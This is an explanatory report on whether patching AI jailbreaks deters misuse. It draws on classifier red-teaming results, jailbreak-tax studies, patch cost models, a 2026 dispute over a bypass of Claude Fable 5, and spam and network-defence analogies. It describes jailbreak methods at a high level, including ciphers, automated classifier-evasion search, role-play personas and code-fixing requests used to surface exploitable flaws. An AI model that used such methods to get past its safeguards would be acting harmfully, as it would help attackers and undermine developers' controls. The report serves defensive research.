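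The strongest evidence against the second premise comes from filters that block weapons information. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic described new versions of the company's *Constitutional Classifiers* and reported tests of the older one. Attackers sent the older version 695,000 queries and found 13 serious vulnerabilities, or about one per 53,000 queries. A vulnerability counted as serious only if it got harmful answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is harder than getting an agent to send one email, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 13 to 110 attempts above. But the gap is so large that it would be misleading to call finding another method easy here, at least for the first person to find it.

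### The jailbreak tax

An attacker who switches technique may also get worse answers. A model that has to decode a scrambled question, play a part and disguise its reply has more opportunities to make mistakes. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and found a way to measure it. It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so they made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions instead. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attacker loses:

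tax = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without jailbreak

The accuracy results include only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals do not affect them. The worst attack reduced the model's accuracy in maths by 92%, while others reduced it by almost nothing. How often a jailbreak got past the refusals was only weakly related to how good the answers were.

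Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks that could evade the older classifiers also made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, losing 56% and 34% of its normal score. Each question has four possible answers, so the first attack left the model only slightly better than guessing, which would score about 25%. An attacker following such answers through a long laboratory procedure would probably fail. The researchers took little comfort from this, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that somebody could find one that reduced accuracy less.

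Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) that jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in more capable models. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 8%. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.6 averaged 87% under attack, well above Opus 4's score without a jailbreak.

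This contradicts Nikolić and colleagues, who had found that the tax was no lower for larger models. The choice of attacks may explain some of the difference. Most of the 28 jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, and Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models could decode ciphers that weaker ones could not. In the earlier study, the attacks with the highest tax had another AI rewrite the request. If the rewriting lost or changed a detail, even a very capable model could not recover it.

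Most of the 28 jailbreaks did not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so an average over all of them is not quite what a defender needs. Only one, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, combined a high chance of evading the classifiers with little loss of model accuracy. It uses an automated search to find text that misleads the classifier without changing the question itself. It evaded the classifiers on 92–100% of harmful biology prompts, and Opus 4.6 lost about 2% of its accuracy. The attacker needs the skill and resources to run the search, so the main obstacle to switching is effort rather than worse answers.

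The tax may still be substantial for long tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues had an Opus 4.6 agent do multi-step biology research, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. They warn that a more skilled attacker might adapt the jailbreaks better, and they advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe unless they have measured it for that model, jailbreak and task. The tax hardly matters for simple misuse, since a slightly worse phishing email can still fool people.

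### From effort to harm

Attack success rates don't measure the resources an attacker used. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) adapts the "work factor" from cryptography to measure how much computation an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Timm and colleagues measure the attacker's cost in dollars instead. Neither figure measures how much harm a safeguard prevents, because that depends on who is attacking and how long they keep trying.

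Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to connect the two in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below some limit. Theirs concerns novices who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests, then pays skilled testers to get answers past the safeguards and records how long they spend. Each answer gets a grade from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as a model without safeguards would give, so a jailbreak that makes the answers worse lowers the grade. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans. This produces a curve, *E*(*r*), showing the time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

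Experts also estimate how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × (average chance of success)

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from each success. The average covers all the lengths of time that attackers might spend. Safeguards work by wasting some of that time. If an attacker would have made *r* requests in time *t* with an unguarded model, then

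chance with safeguards after *t* + *E*(*r*) = chance without safeguards after *t*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers make ten attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage. Suppose also that evading the safeguards takes as long as the work itself, so an attacker needs six months with the guarded model to do what would take three with an unguarded one.

| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Chance with no AI | Chance with unguarded AI | Chance with guarded AI |
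|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 6 months | 10% | 4% | 20% | 10% |

With no AI, the average chance of success is 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 4%, or 0.7%, so ten attempts cause expected damage of $7 million a year. The same calculation gives $62 million with the unguarded model and $22 million with the guarded one. The guarded model therefore adds $15 million a year, compared with $55 million for the unguarded model.

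Now suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak that takes an afternoon to learn. The attacker has to learn it only once, however many requests follow, so the added damage returns to almost $55 million. If the developer blocks it and attackers need two days to find another, the figure barely changes, because two days is a small part of a project that takes several months. In this model, a safeguard that delays the attacker on every request prevents far more damage than one that delays them only once.

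The developer has some time to react. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, using their own example numbers, and the risk took three months to cross their limit. They propose that developers commit to fixing such a jailbreak, or restricting access to the model, within one month.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and accept that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it treats the number of attempts as fixed, although an AI model that makes success more likely could attract more people. It also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Someone who has to get past safeguards for every answer might ask only for the few that save the most time, so the real risk could be higher than the estimate. The method is also hard to apply when a few requests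 can do serious harm, because the attacker may finish before the developer notices that anything has changed.

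## What a patch buys

A patch is worth the extra trouble it causes the attacker, which depends on the next method available. Suppose an attacker would spend up to $200 worth of money and time to get some result from a model. The attacker knows four methods, which cost $50, $60, $75 and $300, and always uses the cheapest one that still works.

| What the developer does | Cheapest method left | Attacker's profit |
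|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | $150 |
| Patches the $50 method | $60 | $140 |
| Patches the $60 method too | $75 | $125 |
| Patches the $75 method too | $300 | None, so the attacker gives up |
| Patches nothing, but adds $160 to every method | $210 | None, so the attacker gives up |

The first patch adds $10 to the attacker's costs and the second adds another $15, which is roughly what we would expect from the third premise. The third patch ends the attacks, because the only remaining method costs more than the result is worth. The first two patches were not wasted, since the third works only with them in place, but a developer who stopped after two would have gained very little.

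The measure in the last row acts on something that all four methods need. It works at once because it adds more to the cost of each method than the attacker's $150 profit. A weaker shared measure can still reduce the number of patches needed. If it adds $130, the methods cost $180, $190, $205 and $430, and two patches are enough.

The approaches differ more when somebody finds a fifth method that costs $55. After three patches, the attacker returns and makes a profit of $145. With the $160 measure in place, if the new method needs the same step, it costs $215 and the attacker stays away.

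Real attackers value the result differently. The first patch deters opportunists who would pay between $50 and $60, but neither approach deters a committed attacker who would pay $5,000. The example also leaves out the developer's work and the effect on customers. Three patches that take an afternoon each may be a better choice than a shared measure that takes a year to build and annoys thousands of customers.

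### When it makes sense to wait for attacks

Böhme and Moore (2010) argue that patching only after an attack can be the rational policy, even though it can look negligent. They use the "iterated weakest link" model, which they first presented in 2009. In the model, a defender faces 25 possible attacks and can buy a separate defence against each. The defender knows what the defences cost, but can only estimate what each attack would cost an attacker. In every round, the defender chooses which defences to buy. The attacker, who knows the true cost of each attack, then uses the cheapest one that still works, if doing so is profitable.

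In their main example, the defender has an asset worth $1 million and loses $25,000 to each successful attack. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. If these estimates are exactly right, the best policy is to buy 11 defences at the start. The cheapest of the 14 remaining attacks then costs $26,000, so none of them is profitable if attackers gain what the defender loses.

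The table shows that uncertainty changes the best policy, both for a defender who can buy defences only once and for one who can add more later.

| Level of uncertainty | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One chance to buy** | | | | |
| Defences bought at the start | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | – | – |
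| **Can add defences later** | | | | |
| Defences bought at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

At level 1, a defender who can wait suffers more than twice as many attacks as one with a single chance, but gets a much better return because they spend less on defences that nobody would have tested. At levels 4 and 8, a defender with a single chance knows so little about what to protect that the best choice is to buy nothing. A defender who can react buys a few defences, then learns from attacks which others are worth buying.

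AI developers can seldom tell in advance which jailbreak will be easiest, so they are probably near the uncertain end of this table, which favours patching. However, the example assumes that a successful attack costs 2.5% of the asset, so the defender can afford to learn from several. Waiting to learn from the first successful attack makes little sense if that attack could release a pathogen. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's losses. They note that a policy that suits the defender may still be bad for the public. This concern applies to AI misuse, where most victims are not the developer's customers.

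In the model, each attack also has its own defence, so the model can't be used to value a defence that works against several attacks. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends it to include spending on secure design before a product's release. In that version, early spending reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs, which is closer to what a goal-based safeguard is meant to do.

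### How many methods are open at once

So far the list of methods has been fixed, but people keep finding new jailbreaks. Suppose they find three a week and the developer takes two weeks to fix each one. On average six are then open at any time. In general, if people find *r* methods a week and each fix takes *w* weeks, the average number open is *r* × *w*, and

chance that none is open = e^(−*r* × *w*)

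With six methods open on average, the chance that none is open at a given moment is e^−6, or about 0.25%, which is roughly one day a year. If the developer fixes each method in a day, the average falls to 3/7 and the chance rises to about 65%. To have no open method 95% of the time, the developer would need to finish each fix in about three hours.

Only the product of the two numbers matters. A developer that still takes two weeks to fix each jailbreak can also reach 65% if people find a new method only about every five weeks. Developers can therefore make jailbreaks harder to find instead of fixing them faster.

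The formula assumes that discoveries are independent and arrive at a steady rate, which is doubtful. One new idea often leads to a burst of variations, and a new model attracts many testers. If discoveries came six at a time, about once every two weeks, six would still be open on average, but the chance of having none open would be e^−1, or 37%. The formula also assumes that the developer can work on any number of fixes at once, but a team that finished only two a week would fall further behind every week. Finally, the formula counts every method equally, although one that costs $300 is no use to the attacker in the first example.

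Nobody can put real numbers into the formula, because developers don't routinely publish how long their fixes take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, call for an independent body to publish these figures. They think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but many companies offer outsiders no proper way to report one. Any time a report sits unread adds to the time before the jailbreak is fixed. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

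### Patches that cover a family of attacks

The early history of ChatGPT fits the third premise well. Soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022, users began sharing prompts that told it to play a character with no rules. When a prompt stopped working, they revised the character and shared the new version. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) lists role-play among the early handmade jailbreaks, along with persuasion and languages in which models had little safety training. Researchers then built programs to find jailbreaks automatically, which made new versions even easier to produce.

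A patch can block more than the exact prompt that led to it, though. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried to block whole families of jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. They had a language model describe the strategy behind a successful jailbreak, then write up to 1,000 imitations per strategy aimed at other harmful requests. They used these imitations, along with harmless prompts, to retrain a filter that checks what users type.

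They tested the filter on six strategies, using GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. They also tested it on a variant of each strategy that it had not seen in training. For example, if the original attack hid the request in one kind of code, the variant used another. Retrained on one example of each strategy, the filter reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and 93.6% on the variants. An attack that had worked half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time if it used an original strategy, or about 3% if it used a variant. The filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

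Much of the filter's improvement came from the imitations. When it trained without them, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules to catch the attacks. These rules did well on the original strategies but much worse on the variants.

In the cost example, a patch like this might close the $50 and $60 methods together if they were versions of the same trick. This weakens the third premise, which assumes that a patch closes only one method. But Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so their test didn't include an attacker searching for a way past the retrained filter, as an adaptive test would. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the system learns might design attacks around it.

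They also say that a fast response is likely to work only if the developer notices a new jailbreak before it does much damage. This is easier if people first try the jailbreak on trivial requests, such as getting the model to swear. It also helps if serious harm takes a long series of exchanges rather than one answer.

Later work has tried to automate the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a filter adapted to new waves of attacks within 2 to 38 training updates (median 2) and got no worse at judging familiar prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter in commercial use that was retrained six times on failures found in its live traffic. The tests covered three new jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content that the filter had not addressed before. A filter that judges content also needs patches, because its developers can't list every kind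 of harm in advance.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 shows how much can depend on a single patch. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which it considered better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block access to those skills.

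The safeguards included filters that deliberately blocked many probably harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". It is meant to leave a jailbreak that only just gets past the filters with something harmless or borderline, while the dangerous abilities remain blocked.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past the filters. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, who had built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used code with known or planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the fixes. Anthropic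 says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use a request to fix code to look for weaknesses in other people's software. Amazon reported the problem to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 June.

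The two sides disagree about what happened next. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a post in which the presidential adviser David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is clearly serious. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

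An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything.

That afternoon the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

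Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so removing Fable 5 did very little to hinder them.

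The government was concerned about the underlying model. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. Mythos could link several flaws into a complete attack without human help. A bypass that released that ability would have been serious, but there is no sign that this one did. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose, and from an expert it had consulted, but the public accounts of Amazon's report do not contradict them on this point.

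Moussouris objected to any patch, writing that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders, who need to find and repair flaws every day. The trick was an ordinary request with a legitimate use, and the same problem arises well beyond hacking. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the export controls, though Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report.

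The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic said the filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also admitted that the new filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that she had warned about exactly this.

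Anthropic was able to block the behaviour, but Moussouris seems to have been right that doing so would hurt defenders. How much it hurt them is unclear, because Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the filter stopped. The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't show how long it would take to find another. By Anthropic's account of the alternatives, the patch gave very little protection against attackers. Its main benefit to the company was that people could use Fable 5 again.

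One lasting result may be a better way to decide which patches matter. Anthropic began to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily someone could learn of it. Amazon's technique would score low on how far it goes beyond existing tools and, after a week of headlines, high on how easily someone could learn of it.

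### A proof that guardrails can never be complete

US officials wanted guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. On the day the model launched, NIST, the US government's standards institute, had publicised a mathematical proof that such guardrails are impossible. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

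Vassilev starts from the set of prompts that a policy forbids. This set is infinite if prompts can be any length, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. He then picks a large number *n* and considers this statement about a forbidden prompt *x*:

"Every program that outputs *x* is more than *n* bits long."

Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. A program could search through every possible proof until it found one that proves the statement for some forbidden prompt, then output that prompt and stop.

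This search program is short. Suppose *n* is a million, which takes about 20 bits to write, and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, for a total of 10,020. If the search succeeded, this program would output a prompt that only programs of more than a million bits can output. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. The statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, but no checker can prove it for any of them.

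From this, Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about how short a program could output the prompt, and a filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without proving anything about program lengths. Vassilev also defines his set as the prompts that the policy blocks, so the proof isn't about prompts that evade it. A filter that rejects every prompt is a counterexample, since it is finite and nothing gets past it.

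Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit prompt length, but it relies on the same statement and has the same gap. Under that limit, a complete list of forbidden prompts exists in principle, although nobody could write it out.

Attackers may well be able to get past any filter that people would want to use. In testing, they have found ways past nearly every filter they have studied seriously. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

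If the proof worked, it would count against goal-based filters as much as technique-based ones. Vassilev's definition of a checker covers any rule, including one that examines the model's answer instead of the user's prompt. The result would not apply to a model that had never learned the dangerous information, because he limits it to systems that contain something worth extracting.

It would also not show how much an attack costs to find. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack, and he recommends constant testing, regular updates and preparation for the attacks that succeed. He aims to ensure that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", which is the condition for deterrence in the $200 example, where the $300 method stayed open throughout but was of no use to the attacker.

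## What every route to a goal has in common

The fourth premise, that all routes to a goal share something a defender can block, holds better for some kinds of attack than others. Researchers have checked it most thoroughly for the sale of counterfeit goods through spam.

### Routes, steps and cuts

One way to look for a shared step is to draw the routes to a goal as a graph, with steps as points joined by arrows. Each route is a path from the start to the goal. Suppose a fraudster who wants pensioners' savings can write messages with either of two chatbots or by hand, and can send them by email or text, but can collect the money only through a bank account in a false name. That makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 routes. Two routes close if one chatbot refuses every request, three close if email providers stop the messages, and all six close if no bank will open the account.

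A cut is a set of steps whose removal leaves no route to the goal. In this example, email and text messages together form a cut, and the bank account is a cut on its own. A shared step is a one-step cut, because every known route runs through it.

In 1927, the mathematician Karl Menger proved that the smallest number of steps a defender must block to stop every route equals the largest number of routes that share no steps. Suppose the fraudster can also take payment in gift cards. There are now 12 routes, including two that share no steps. One uses a chatbot, email and the bank account, and the other uses text messages written by the fraudster and gift cards. Blocking one step can't stop both, so the defender has to block at least two.

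In the six-route version, the fraudster wants the bank account only to get the savings, but cannot replace it the way they could replace a refused prompt. In AI misuse, possible shared steps include obtaining the harmful content of an answer, the specialist knowledge behind it, and the permissions that a hijacked agent needs.

### What a spam sale needs

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced spam sales from the email to the delivery. They gathered nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and visited a large sample of the sites. They identified 45 sales programmes, which sold medicines, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software. To find out who handled the money and the goods, they attempted 120 purchases, and 56 of the payments went through.

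Most spammers in this trade were only advertisers. They earned a commission, typically 30–50%, from a programme that supplied the online shop, took the payments and arranged delivery. The researchers divided a sale into three stages: advertising, which gets the message to the customer; "click support", which covers the domain name and the servers behind the link; and "realization", which covers payment and delivery.

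Many parties took part in a sale that began with one email advertising Viagra. A network of hijacked computers sent the email. Its link used a Russian domain name, which a server in China directed to a website hosted in Brazil. A bank in Azerbaijan took the payment, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

Earlier research had concentrated on advertising, so Levchenko and colleagues looked for bottlenecks in the other two stages:

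| What the seller needs | Available substitutes | Cost or time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers | As little as $30 a month |
| Supplier of goods | 13 seen, probably many more | Not measured |
| Bank that accepts card payments | 13 seen, of which three served over 95% of the advertised goods | Five days or more |

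The researchers saw as many banks as suppliers, so counting them would not have identified the bottleneck. Banks were hard to replace because few of the thousands of others would knowingly take such customers, and opening an account involved checks by several companies. High concentration does not always indicate a bottleneck either. A single Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a seller who lost a domain there could buy another elsewhere for about a dollar.

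The 95% figure is based on the assumption that each programme used the same bank for all its sites. The test purchases contradicted this in only two cases. The researchers kept buying for four more months and saw only one new bank. This is good evidence that sellers relied on few banks, but weaker evidence that they could not have found others, because hardly anyone was yet making a concerted effort to cut them off.

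### What happened when payments stopped

That effort began in 2011. Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines for banks that broke them. Brand owners began making test purchases and sending the evidence to the card networks, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act. For two years, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (*Priceless*, 2012) followed 40 programmes that sold medicines or software. They attempted 676 orders and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints.

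In all but a few cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a seller who had stopped using an account.

| Result of later orders | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment through another bank | 45% | 69% |
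| No successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly pushed sellers to other banks and did much less to stop sales. Among software sellers, the share with no further successful purchase was 38% after complaints and 18% otherwise, but only 16 of their accounts had received complaints. Among medicine sellers, the share was lower after complaints.

The move could still be very expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of such a seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and a seller who lost an account could lose all the money held back. McCoy and colleagues say the amount often exceeded $1 million.

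Software sellers suffered most. One software company complained about all the programmes selling counterfeit software and pursued each new account those programmes opened. Several shut down, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for this software. A banking crisis hit one of the sellers' Latvian banks at about the same time, so the complaints may not account for all the disruption.

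The surviving sellers adapted in several ways:

- They screened customers to keep out test buyers. Some phoned to confirm orders, and others demanded scans of identity documents. This drove away real customers too, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders still went through.
- They stopped selling the complainant's products. Two software programmes kept their banks this way, because only the owner of a brand could complain about it. Some pharmacies replaced branded drugs with generic versions.
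- They disguised their payments. In 2010, close to 90% of the pharmacies' card transactions carried the correct code for the type of business. By mid-2012, nearly 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.
- They tried other ways to get paid, including Western Union, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. The software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin had little success.

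The two programmes that dropped a brand exposed a gap in the defence. Payment was a shared step, but the complaints that triggered the block depended on which brands a seller offered, and sellers could easily change those. A safeguard can therefore act on a shared step but still depend on the attacker's technique to decide when to act.

Payment has also been a weak point in the criminal trade in "booters", services that flood a website with traffic for a fee. Park (2016) reports in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that undermining one of their payment systems limited what the sellers could do and made accepting payments riskier.

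### How network defenders use the idea

Defenders of computer networks have to choose which traces of an intruder to look for. In March 2013, the security specialist David Bianco drew a diagram called the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks these traces by how much trouble an attacker has when a defender can detect and block each one.

Hashes, which are digital fingerprints of particular files, are at the bottom. They are very accurate, but changing a single bit of a file produces a different hash. Internet addresses come next, then domain names, then distinctive traces that the attacker's software leaves on a network or computer. Tools are above those, and an attacker who loses the use of one has to find or build another and learn to use it. The attacker's ways of working are at the top. An attacker who can no longer use any of them has to give up or start over.

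In *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013), Bianco combined the pyramid with the "kill chain", a model of the stages an intruder must pass through. Defenders sort the traces they know about by stage, then use the pyramid to decide which ones at each stage deserve the most effort. This is close to looking for a shared step on a graph, although an attacker could eventually replace even the methods at the top of the pyramid.

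ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, has a similar hierarchy. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, describe its tactics as high-level goals, its techniques as actions and its procedures as specific implementations. The October 2026 version lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The April version had the same number of tactics, but 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques, according to the security company SCYTHE. MITRE did change the list of tactics in April, by splitting "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment".

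Techniques therefore multiply while tactics hardly change, as the fourth premise would suggest. This supports the premise only weakly, because the list of tactics is short partly by design. A tactic such as "stealth" is too broad to block, and an intruder need not use every tactic, so a defender needs something more concrete that many techniques have in common.

In 2023, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released a method for finding what every route to a goal has in common. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a later version. The method scores each signal from 1 to 5 by how hard it is for an attacker to avoid producing it. The levels below come from version 3.0.0 (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2025). The examples concern scheduled tasks, a Windows feature that runs programs at set times. Administrators use it for maintenance, and intruders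 use it to keep their own software running.

| Level | What the signal depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value that is easy to change | The name of the task |
| 2 | A tool the attacker brings | A trace of the attacker's own software |
| 3 | A tool already on the computer | Use of the built-in scheduling program |
| 4 | Some ways of carrying out the technique | A log entry that Windows makes for most new tasks |
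| 5 | Every known way of carrying it out | Entries for the task in the Windows settings database |

Most detection rules combine signals. If a rule requires two signals at once, the attacker only has to avoid the easier one, so the rule gets the lower of the two scores. If either signal is enough, the attacker has to avoid both, so the rule gets the higher score. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* makes an exception for two level 4 signals that together cover every known method, and scores the pair 5 because they form a cut.

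The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Build a Robust Detection* calls a set of signals a "spanning set" if every way of carrying out the technique triggers it. The settings entries meet this definition for scheduled tasks, but the guide recommends the level 4 log entry instead, because alerting on every settings entry would produce too many alerts about legitimate activity. The log entry produces fewer false alarms but misses tasks that an attacker writes straight into the settings database.

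The guide then excludes known harmless tasks by the command they run rather than by name, because an intruder can give a task any name.

A newer part of the method measures how many routes a set of rules covers. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) gives the example of a technique with eight known implementations, of which a company's rules detect two. A chart might still mark the technique as covered, even though an intruder could avoid the rules by using any of the other six.

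Whether a step is shared depends on which goal the defender puts at the end of the graph. Every way of scheduling a task includes the settings entry, but intruders who want to stay on the computer can keep their software running by other means. Even perfect coverage of scheduled tasks would therefore block only one technique.

### Five tests of a useful shared step

These cases suggest five tests for deciding whether a shared step is worth blocking:

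1. **It is necessary.** No known route to the goal avoids it. Card payments nearly passed this test for spam sales. In earlier research that McCoy and colleagues cite, they brought in over 95% of a large online pharmacy's revenue.
2. **It has few substitutes.** Nearly every spam shop also needed a domain name, but blocking one domain did little good when there were so many others. The kind of resource can be necessary even when each example of it is disposable.
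3. **It is slow to replace.** A long interruption costs the attacker money or time, and gives the defender a chance to find the replacement.
4. **The defender can see it.** A seller's bank becomes visible only when someone completes a purchase, which is why sellers worked so hard to screen out test buyers.
5. **Legitimate people make little use of it.** Closing a counterfeiter's account affects few honest businesses, whereas blocking all scheduled tasks would disrupt routine maintenance.

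The second and third tests can make a large difference to what a block costs the attacker. Levchenko and colleagues calculate that cost by adding the price of a replacement to the revenue lost while the seller obtains it. Suppose a shop takes $5,000 a day. If it loses a domain and needs ten minutes and $5 to replace it, the total cost is about $40. If it loses its bank and needs ten days to find another, it loses $50,000 in sales. If the old bank was holding back 10% of revenue for 180 days, the shop could lose another $90,000. The $140,000 total is an upper estimate because some customers might return later, but even a tenth of it is hundreds of times the cost of losing the domain.

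A step can pass some of these tests and still be useless to a defender. Every online attacker needs an internet connection, for example, but so does every legitimate user. Adams and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which a signal that attackers find hard to avoid may also be common in normal activity. This is why the fifth test is often the hardest to pass.

### Routes missing from the graph

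The main objection to the fourth premise is that a graph shows only the routes defenders know, and attackers may find others. The spam sellers' use of a car rental agency's account is one example, and Bitcoin is a more worrying one. It failed as a substitute for cards in 2012, when customers could buy from another shop instead, but ransomware gangs later usually took payment in cryptocurrency. Their victims had a much stronger reason to learn how to use it.

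A step that every route shares may not stay shared, but blocking it can still be worthwhile because attackers need time to find a new route, which may work less well. Sellers of counterfeit software lost accounts, customers and in some cases their whole business while they looked for alternatives.

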